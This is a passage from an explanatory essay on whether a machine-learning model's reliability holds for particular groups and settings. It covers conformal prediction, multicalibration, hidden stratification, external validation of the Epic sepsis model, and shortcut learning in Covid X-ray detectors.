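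They tested the method by predicting violent crime rates in American communities, using 650 communities to set the thresholds and 694 to check the results. They assumed that the user cared most about equal coverage for communities of different racial make-up. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 90% coverage on average, but not when they gave more weight to communities with a larger share of one racial group. Their method reached 90% under all of those weightings. They had not asked for the same protection by age or income, and the method's diagnostics showed coverage that was too low in older communities and too high in rich ones.

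Weighting also matters for distribution shift. If the user can list in advance how the mix of inputs might change, the guarantee also holds after any of those changes, as long as they are covariate shifts, which don't change the probability of each answer for a given input. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that users rarely know which shifts to list, and that the prediction sets can become too large to be useful.

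The trouble at hospital B comes from a diagnosis, which the doctor doesn't know in advance. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows groups defined by the correct answer as well as the input, such as SARS patients under 25. The hospital could use it to require that 90% of SARS patients get a set that includes SARS. The actual share can again differ more from the target when there are more groups or the groups are rarer.

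A hospital could also try to protect every group of similar patients, in the spirit of Buijsman's proposal, by counting everyone within some distance of some point as a group. Whether that works depends on how many measurements define the distance. Barber and colleagues use the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which a family of groups can pick out every possible subset. For groups based on distance, it is one more than the number of measurements. They show that a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is no better than the trivial solution when the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of past cases. An X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million measurements, so a hospital that compares X-rays pixel by pixel gains nothing if it has fewer than about 500,000 past X-rays. Someone would first have to choose a few meaningful features to represent each image.

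### Multicalibration

Conformal prediction controls how often the sets are right across all outputs, but the doctor at B has seen one particular output. Calibration is a measure that counts only cases with the same output. A model that outputs probabilities is calibrated if the predicted event happens in 80% of the cases to which it gives 80%, and likewise for every other probability.

Calibration over a whole population can still hide large differences. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give the example of a population in which an event is certain for half the people and impossible for the rest. A model that gives everyone 50% is perfectly calibrated. They therefore proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration within each group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap. For every group S in the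 collection and every predicted value v, apart from a small fraction of cases,

|v − share of S with prediction v for whom the event happens| ≤ α,

where α is the tolerated error.

The algorithm corrects an existing model and can start with one that gives everybody 50%:

1. For each group and each predicted value, compare the prediction with what happened to past cases.
2. When the difference is too large, move the prediction for those cases to the observed share.
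3. Go through the groups again, and stop when no large difference remains.

Suppose the detector reports an 83% probability of Covid with every positive result, which is correct on average over the hundred hospitals. If hospital B is in the collection, the algorithm finds that only 47% of the patients there with this prediction have Covid, and changes their prediction to 47%. If children are also in the collection, a correction for them may make the predictions at B wrong on average, so the algorithm has to check B again.

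The corrections can't go on forever. Each one reduces the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes by the share of cases it affects times the square of the change in the prediction. The correction at B affects 0.2% of all patients and reduces the average by 0.002 × 0.36², or about 0.00026. The average starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections above a given size is limited. The corrections also make the predictions more accurate overall, so the smaller groups do not gain at the expense of everyone else.

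When the algorithm reuses data, it could fit chance patterns in the sample, because its earlier corrections affect which cases it checks later. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the information it gets from the data. The algorithm submits its current prediction for a set of cases and receives a new figure, with random noise added, only if the prediction is too far off.

In their analysis, the number of past cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles it. But the computing time grows a thousandfold, because the algorithm checks the groups one by one. Rare groups require more data. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population instead of 10%, their bound on the number of cases needed is about 32 times as high.

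*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ cases to reach an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with about 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes about a thousand times as many cases instead of a hundred. This larger requirement arises when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks. For a fixed collection of groups, the 1/ε² rate still holds, but the constant factor can double with each additional group.

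This result weights each group's error by the group's size. Hospital B has 1% of the patients, so it can never contribute more than 0.01 to the error, and a guarantee of ε = 0.01 would allow any predictions there. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by defining the error within each group. The theorem also concerns the worst case. To correct one figure at hospital B, the staff only need to follow up a few hundred positive results.

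Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration only for groups that a reasonably simple computation could identify from the recorded information. They argue that calibration in every possible group would require practically perfect predictions, which no small sample can provide. In their example, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days in a city an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast was too high for the two dry days, but nobody could have picked them out beforehand.

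### Grouping a language model's answers

Choosing groups is harder for language models, because people ask them about almost anything. One option is to group cases by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that models trained mainly for English, such as Llama 3, had well-calibrated confidence only in English, while the multilingual model Aya was overconfident in every language tested. An average over all languages would therefore have been a poor guide to how much someone writing in a language other than English could rely on Llama 3's confidence.

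Topics are another obvious choice, but they can hide differences in how a model reached its answers. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked at the written reasoning that the small open model Qwen3-8B produces before it answers. They took a program that estimates the probability that each answer is correct, and multicalibrated it by topic. Among computer-security answers with an estimate of 70–80%, it seemed to work well:

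| Computer-security answers | Average estimate | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning weighed several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| All others | 76.4% | 90.6% |

A user with one of these answers could apply any of the three shares, depending on whether they know what the reasoning looked like. Fedorova and colleagues chose this example because it is striking, and the typical benefit is smaller. On four sets of questions, grouping answers by reasoning as well as topic reduced the average squared error of the estimates by 4.5% to 15% compared with grouping by topic alone, measured on answers not used to make the correction. Grouping by reasoning alone also improved calibration across topics, which suggests that the estimates were wrong partly because of how the model had reasoned.

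To form these groups, another language model reads the reasoning and answers questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. The written reasoning only has to remain correlated with the errors, and it can do so without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. The correlation could change when developers retrain the model.

Fedorova and colleagues also separate two reasons for choosing a group. A provider may need correct estimates on medical questions because mistakes there are dangerous, whether or not the model does worse on them. The provider has no special obligation to be accurate on answers whose reasoning weighed several options, but that group is useful because it helps reveal errors. They prove that adding groups can reduce the overall error only if the new groups provide information about errors that the existing groups don't.

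### Every world or every patient

The impossibility theorem is about what past data can guarantee without assumptions, not how reliable a detector actually is. A detector might be right about every patient whose X-ray shows a certain pattern, even though no amount of data could guarantee this for each image. On Buijsman's view, a doctor who believes those outputs could still be justified. An evidentialist, or a hospital director who has to defend a decision, would want to know what the evidence was, and the theorem means that this evidence must include assumptions as well as past data.

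The theorem also limits how far the global and local views can be combined. Ordinary conformal prediction is reliable in something like Henderson and Horgan's sense, since it keeps its average coverage in every world where new cases come from the same source as past ones, however X-rays and diseases are related there. A more local guarantee would hold for each individual input. No useful method can guarantee its coverage for every input in all of those worlds, so a theory that required this would leave almost nobody justified. The theorem refutes neither view, because Henderson and Horgan require reliability only across a wide range of worlds, and Buijsman only across a limited range of cases.

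The theorems don't determine which groups are the right ones either, because every positive result in this area starts from a list of groups that somebody has already chosen. Even the "true" probability that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues try to predict depends on what information the algorithm has, for example whether the records name the hospital.

For the child at hospital B, multicalibration over children and over patients at B would make the predictions right on average in each group. It would not guarantee this for children at B unless someone added them to the list as a group and followed up enough of them. Until then, the doctor could assume that being a child multiplies the odds of a correct positive result by as much at B as elsewhere. On the figures above, that gives about a 78% chance that the child's positive result is correct. But if SARS is spreading through the local schools,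 the real chance could be lower than the 47% for the whole hospital. The doctor can find this out by asking about the outbreak, but not from the detector's past error rates.

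## Finding out from test results whether a failure is confined

Multicalibration starts from a list of groups, but often nobody knows yet which groups to include. A hospital's staff may have only a model's test results, and want to know whether the errors occur among all kinds of patient or mostly in a few settings. They can split the results by setting, compare the error rates, and search for failing groups that nobody has named. They can then check any groups they find on fresh data, and repeat the process once the model is in use.

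### Splitting the results

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time everywhere except in one setting, which supplies 1% of the cases and where it is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 60% = 97.62%,

only 0.38 points below 98%. In a test of 10,000 cases, chance alone can move the score by about 0.3 points, so the drop is easy to miss. After splitting the results, the failure is obvious, because the 100 cases from that setting contain about 40 errors and the other 9,900 contain about 198.

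A hundred cases are enough to show that something is wrong, but not how wrong. For an accuracy of a measured on n cases, the margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

The margin of error here is about 10 points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,000 cases from the setting. A random sample would need 100,000 cases to include that many, so it usually takes less work to collect extra cases from that setting.

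A model can also be unreliable in a setting where it made no errors, if that setting has few test cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 3/n. A ward with 30 cases and no errors could therefore have an error rate of up to 10%, five times the rate in the model's good settings. Showing that the rate is no higher than 2% would take about 150 cases without an error.

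### Groups that nobody has recorded

Staff can split results only by settings that appear in the records. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and if the test data do not distinguish them, a model may do badly on one kind without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, and tried three ways of detecting it.

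One way to find out whether a failure is confined is for an expert to label subgroups in advance. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures. A model had detected 98.1% of them overall but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones, which made up 6% of the fractures but about a third of those it missed. With so few subtle fractures, the true detection rate for them could be from about 75% to 97%. This approach also can't reveal a subgroup the expert didn't think of.

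Patterns in the errors can also show whether a failure is confined. A radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so it appears on an X-ray only after doctors have found the problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared patients with and without drains using the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected already-treated patients. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose condition could still be fatal.

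The researchers also tried an automatic search, in which a clustering algorithm grouped images with similar internal representations in the model. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors showed a drain, compared with 17% in a cluster with many. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, however, the clusters had nearly the same mix of the subgroups that the researchers knew about. The model's AUC on that collection was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease and 0.91 overall, but the original labels had marked only 60% of patients with this disease as abnormal, so some of the apparent failure may come from wrong labels.

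Automatic search remains difficult. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make a network discard differences that are irrelevant to its task. Its internal representation may then lack the information needed to separate the failing images from the rest. The network can't discard a difference completely if that difference causes errors. Hospital records don't always supply the missing information, because clinically important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026).

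### False alarms

A search through many groups will also find failures that aren't real. Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% everywhere. A group of 100 cases will contain two errors on average, and the chance of six or more is about 1.6%. If a program checks 1,000 such groups, about 15 will have six or more errors by luck, and each will appear to have at least three times the true error rate.

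Requiring ten errors instead of six reduces the chance of any false alarm among the 1,000 groups to less than 4%. The setting with 60% accuracy would still be flagged, with about 40 errors. But a group with a true error rate of 6% would reach ten errors only about 8% of the time, so the stricter rule would miss most moderate failures.

Developers often do better to search with the lenient rule and then check the suspicious groups on new cases. If they test each of the 15 falsely flagged groups on 100 new cases, there is about a 79% chance that all 15 will have fewer than six errors, while a serious failure will show up again. The cases have to be new because developers can use a test set only once, as Grote and colleagues point out about choosing a model, and picking the worst of 1,000 groups is the same kind of choice.

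To collect fresh cases, the testers need a description of the group that they can apply to new patients, such as "collapsed lung without a drain", rather than a list of the images the model got wrong.

### A new mix or a new relation

When a model does worse in a new place, the mix of cases may have changed, or the relation between the inputs and the right answer may have changed. Testers can estimate how much the mix contributed by combining the old accuracy in each group with the new proportions. Take an invented model that moves from one hospital to another:

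| Cases | Share, old hospital | Accuracy, old hospital | Share, new hospital | Accuracy, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 99% | 60% | 99% |
| Severe | 10% | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 97.1% | 100% | 85.0% |

With the old accuracies and the new mix, overall accuracy would be 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 80% = 91.4%. The change in mix therefore explains 5.7 of the 12.1 points lost. The other 6.4 points come from severe cases, where the model is now less accurate.

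Those 6.4 points don't prove that the relation between inputs and answers has changed. The new hospital's severe cases may be more severe, which is a change of mix within the group, or its doctors may define the disease differently. Splitting the group further can help separate these explanations, until the subgroups have too few cases.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a comparison of this kind for 104 models that predict heart disease. The median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to build the models and 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside median to 0.68, so these differences explain about a third of the drop. The outside data came from clinical trials, whose patients tend to be more alike and are therefore harder to rank by risk.

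The relation between inputs and answers can vary even within one hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Part of that gap could come from patient numbers, because an association of the same strength is more likely to reach significance in a ward with more patients. But in particular wards, some standard warning signs, such as a raised white cell count, did not distinguish patients with sepsis from the others. Fixed scoring rules lost accuracy where this happened, while learned models were more stable.

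### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a health-records software company, released a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of the model by University of Michigan researchers on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

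A test at one hospital system couldn't show whether the failure was confined to Michigan. Epic and the Michigan researchers had also defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset from when doctors began to act. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that was less meaningful for patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that another model's measured performance differed substantially depending on the definition.

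Tests elsewhere suggest that the first Epic model was locally unreliable. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital can check these characteristics before it buys a model.

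Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. In each, they set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Visits without sepsis that set off an alert | Alerts that were right |
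|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in all four systems, but a hospital could not simply copy another's threshold. Alerts were right about half as often at Michigan as at Emory, even though a slightly higher proportion of Michigan's patients had sepsis. If the model had flagged patients with and without sepsis at the same rates as at Emory, about 30% of Michigan's alerts would have been right. Only 13% were, because many more patients without sepsis set off alerts there. Wong and colleagues suggest that performance was weaker at the large referral hospitals because their patients are more complex. If so, the hospitals again differ in their mix of patients, this time among those without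 sepsis.

The table also omits patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises against using scores from that hour when there is no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60%.

All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how it performs without adjustment. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version as of August 2025.

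### Whether the best model at home is the best elsewhere

A hospital choosing between several models may hope that their ranking will carry over to its patients, even if their scores don't. The ranking did carry over when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models, plotting each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy in a new setting. On a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet and 88% on wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

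In this pattern, called accuracy on the line, a model that is more accurate in its original setting is usually more accurate in other settings too, although most models lose some accuracy. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On tissue slides that might contain cancer, models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital.

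Even where the pattern holds on average, it can fail for most of the patients. Suppose two models are tried on new patients, of whom 77% belong to one group:

| Group | Model 1, better at home | Model 2, worse at home |
|---|---|---|
| 77% of patients | 70% | 72% |
| The other 23% | 95% | 70% |
| All | 75.8% | 71.5% |

Model 1 is better overall, but model 2 is slightly better for three quarters of the patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each data set and recorded which of them classified each new example correctly. An algorithm then looked for the subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy was most negatively correlated with their accuracy on data from the training setting.

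For chest X-rays, the home data came from four public collections and the new data from a fifth, with 71,433 images. The correlation between accuracy on the home data and accuracy on the new data was 0.86 when all the new images were counted, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Across the datasets, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation ranged from 6% of the new data, for a set of sketches of objects, to about three quarters, for these X-rays.

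Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, summarised the finding in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. The percentages in the paper support a weaker claim, because they give the size of subsets where the correlation was below −0.3. Models with higher accuracy in the original setting tended to do worse on those subsets, but the best model was not necessarily the worst.

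The algorithm also chose the images based on which models got them wrong, and a group defined only by errors doesn't count as a setting. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore measured the correlation on models that weren't used to select the images. It stayed negative, even when those models had a different architecture, though its strength changed. The correlation was still positive on random subsets and close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so neither luck nor general difficulty explains the negative correlation.

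These checks used new models but the same images. Confirming the finding on new patients would require a way to tell which of them belong to the subset, and the available descriptions are weak. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the chosen X-rays, compared with 61% of all the new ones. Knowing that a patient has such a condition would raise the chance that they belong to the subset only from 77% to about 86%. When Salaudeen and colleagues had other AI models describe the subsets of photographs, the descriptions were inconsistent. The study gives a hospital good reason not to choose a model by its average alone, but it doesn't identify a setting where the hospital should stop using the model.

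It is still uncertain how common such reversals are. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features were enough to make the relation negative. Salaudeen and colleagues found strongly positive correlations on their subsets when they tested general models that handle both pictures and text. They warn that these correlations don't show robustness, because the home data and the new data may have been equally familiar or equally unfamiliar to those models.

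*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting a model's accuracy in a new setting without collecting any diagnoses there, and found that they fail when the groups in the data have strong misleading correlations. A hospital that suspects such a problem therefore needs some cases with known diagnoses.

### Many hospitals or one hospital many times

Researchers disagree about where those cases should come from. External validation means testing a finished model on patients who were not in the data used to build it, usually from another place or a later time. Van Calster and colleagues think no such test is conclusive, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They recommend testing at many sites to learn how much performance varies. One model for predicting deaths from Covid had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. In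 a new group, the AUC could be expected to fall between 0.63 and 0.87, and the number of deaths between 23% and 189% of the number predicted.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, and keep testing it afterwards. The hospital can start with old records, then run the model in silent mode, where no one acts on its outputs, and compare them with the eventual diagnoses. They doubt that every model should work everywhere, since many inputs reflect how a particular hospital operates. They would want an explanation if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

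Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before use and monitoring afterwards, so the two positions are closer than they appear from the titles. The two sides still disagree about whether outside tests are worth doing, which depends partly on how many cases a hospital can collect. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that requires at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. MetroHealth had 1,850 sepsis cases in about a year, so it could collect 100 in three weeks. A hospital with 3,000 stays a year and sepsis in 4% of them would need ten months. For a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, the same hospital would need more than 30 years.

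Tests for small hospitals and rare diseases therefore need data from elsewhere, even though those data may not match the local patients. Outside tests can also help a hospital decide which models are worth testing locally. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the sensible middle position that testing should match the intended use. Local and silent tests may be enough for a model that one hospital will use, while a model meant for many hospitals also needs testing across them. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner and Singh, argue for local evaluation.

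Practice falls short of both proposals. According to *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, recent reporting guidelines treat external validation as essential, but *From bedside to bench* describes it as still relatively rare in biomedical research on predictive AI. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* notes that many approved medical devices have had no external validation. A hospital therefore can't assume that anyone has tested an approved device on patients like its own.

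A good local result can also go out of date. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, slightly overestimated the risk in Britain and Ireland in 2001, predicting an average of 5.6% when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6% and only 2.8% died. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

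Monitoring becomes harder once doctors act on a model's outputs. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents an illness, the records will show a false alarm. Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used depends partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have been a better check, but the hospitals could not turn off alerts that they relied on to care for patients.

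## What a failure in one setting says about outputs in another

Suppose a doctor at hospital A learns that tests have confirmed the Covid detector fails at hospital B. At A, 83% of positive results are still right. Whether the doctor should now trust them less depends on why the detector fails at B. The cause may be something rare at A, such as SARS cases, which B has in large numbers. Or the detector may have a fault in how it reaches even its correct results at A, which hasn't caused trouble there yet.

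### A missing category or a shortcut

In Vandenburgh's example, the detector has no category for SARS, but it gets its correct results in the right way, from the changes that Covid causes in the lungs.

A second detector might ignore the lungs and respond to the letter that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. Both hospitals X-ray patients with severe infections on a portable machine whose letter has an unusual shape. At A nearly all of these patients have Covid, while at B about half have SARS. The letter is a shortcut, and the second detector could have exactly the same error rates as the first at both hospitals, so counting errors would not be enough to tell them apart.

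The difference matters when conditions at A change. The first detector will get worse there if SARS arrives. The second will also get worse if A replaces its portable machine, and it could suddenly fail on patients it used to classify correctly.

A missing category can also be a sign of a wider problem. The first detector may respond to any cloudiness in the lungs. An outbreak of bacterial pneumonia at A would then cause the same trouble as SARS does at B, so it isn't enough for the doctor at A to know that SARS is rare there.

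### What the Covid detectors of 2020 had learned

Researchers built many Covid detectors in the first year of the pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built theirs in the usual way and then studied what the models responded to. They combined 408 Covid images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 images without Covid from one American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources, even in lettering, perfectly predicted the diagnosis. They also assembled a second dataset from a single region of Spain, with 1,596 Covid images and 96,270 others, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts.

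Models trained on either collection had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same collection, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so they lost roughly half their advantage over guessing.

Such a drop could occur simply because the new images are harder to classify. Published images may show unusually clear signs of Covid, for example, while some patients who test positive have normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish image as Covid only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The gap remained, and simpler models did no better.

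They then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also letter markers, image edges and shoulders. To test whether these features affected the output, the researchers edited the images. When they swapped the letter markers of a Covid image and a non-Covid image, the model's probability of Covid for the non-Covid image rose from about one in a million to 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. For the Covid image, the probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%. Moving the shoulders in another non-Covid image raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120, so the model would still have given the right answer. These figures come from individual images, but they suggest that several features usually contributed to an output.

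DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of Covid accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. A correct output could therefore have been based mainly on the lungs or mainly on a marker. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, a 2021 study, gives an example of a correct Covid result with a probability of 93.8%. The saliency map shows a common pattern, in which the model focuses on bone and soft tissue instead of the cloudy patches across both lungs that are typical of the disease.

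Good results at a new hospital don't rule out shortcuts either. Shoulders sat higher in the Covid images of both collections, and other models could recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. A model that relied on such features could do fairly well on both collections without detecting Covid. Even the AUCs of 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore be partly due to shortcuts.

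*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on images from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in one system than in the other. The model's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled patients, but 0.805 and 0.733 within the two systems separately. Ranking the pooled patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861. Recognising the hospital system is therefore a shortcut that can raise a model's pooled score, but it doesn't help a doctor tell which of two patients in the same ward is more likely to have pneumonia.

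Later work suggests that much depends on how people collect the images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each test for one shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a program can separate the Covid images from the rest by sharpness alone, the collection contains that shortcut. The programs detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The programs can only detect shortcuts that somebody thought to test for.

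Collecting more images does not always help. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), adding a large outside collection to the training data made a model worse at recognising four of nine diseases in its original setting. Labelling the diseased areas in more detail worked better and could significantly improve results at other hospitals.

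### Models with equal scores and different faults

Chance can also determine whether a model learns a shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data. Test scores then can't be used to choose between these models, though they may behave very differently in use.

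In a standard model of an epidemic, parameters that fit the early data equally well can predict very different peaks. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how long the infection lasts. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. Suppose cases grow by 10% a day. An infection with β = 0.3 that lasts 5 days and one with β = 0.15 that lasts 20 days both fit the data. But at the peak, about 6% of the population would be infected at once in the first scenario and about 30% in the second. More data from the early days would not help to choose between them.

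Image classifiers are underspecified in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one classifier on the same photographs, varying only the random seed, which sets the model's starting point and the order of its examples. All the copies scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test photographs (standard deviation 0.1 percentage points). On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7% (standard deviation 2.4 points), and a copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on these. A larger classifier trained on far more images was more accurate, but its copies also varied more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones.

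The medical evidence is weaker. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. There were only 287 such images, but a statistical check suggested that the small sample didn't explain the difference. Ten copies of a skin-disease model seemed to vary more than chance would predict on one of the four skin types examined (p = 0.03). But four independent checks would produce at least one such result by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

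Retraining can therefore help explain a failure. If every copy of the Covid detector fails at B, the training data are probably responsible, for example because they contain no SARS cases. If only some copies fail, more than one rule fit the training data, and which rule each copy learned was a matter of chance. The developers might then be able to pick a copy that works at B, if they have some cases from B to test the copies on.

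It also matters whether A and B use the same copy of the model. According to DeGrave, quoted in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, researchers had often published instructions for building a detector instead of the detector itself, and the same instructions could produce a range of models because of randomness in training. If each hospital built its own detector, a failure at B would be weaker evidence about A. Similarly, the old version's good record at A doesn't automatically apply to a retrained version.

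*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, examines whether clinicians' experience can help where the data leave a model underspecified.

### How much to infer from one failure

The doctor at A doesn't know whether the detector has a fault that both hospitals share, but can estimate the chance that it does. Suppose the doctor starts with a 20% chance of a shared fault. If the fault is shared, a failure at B has a probability of 0.9. If any fault is confined to a few settings, B is unlikely to be one of them, so the probability is only 0.2. By Bayes' theorem,

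P(shared fault | failure at B) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 53%.

The failure makes a shared fault much more likely, but the probability is still close to 50%. The hospitals can learn more by testing for a shortcut directly. They could paste the lungs from some X-rays onto the backgrounds of others and see whether accuracy drops. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a drop if the fault is shared and a 10% chance if it isn't. A drop would then raise the probability of a shared fault to about 91%, and no drop would lower it to about 11%.

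These probabilities matter most at a hospital that has never tested the detector. Suppose hospital C has the same mix of patients as A, and that 83% of its positive results will be right if the fault is confined, but only 50% if it is shared.

| What the doctors know | Chance of a shared fault | Positive results expected to be right at C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about B | 20% | 76% |
| The detector failed at B | 53% | 66% |
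| It failed at B, and swapping backgrounds caused a drop | 91% | 53% |
| It failed at B, and swapping backgrounds caused no drop | 11% | 79% |

At hospital A, the figure is 83% in every row because the hospital has measured it on its own patients. A shared fault wouldn't change how often the detector has been right there, but it would make that record a poorer guide to the detector's accuracy after A buys a new X-ray machine.

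The result depends heavily on the assumption that B has a 0.2 probability of failure if the fault is confined. Suppose auditors chose to test B because they knew it had many SARS patients and suspected a problem. The probability of failure might then be 0.6 even with a confined fault, and the chance of a shared fault would rise only to 27%.

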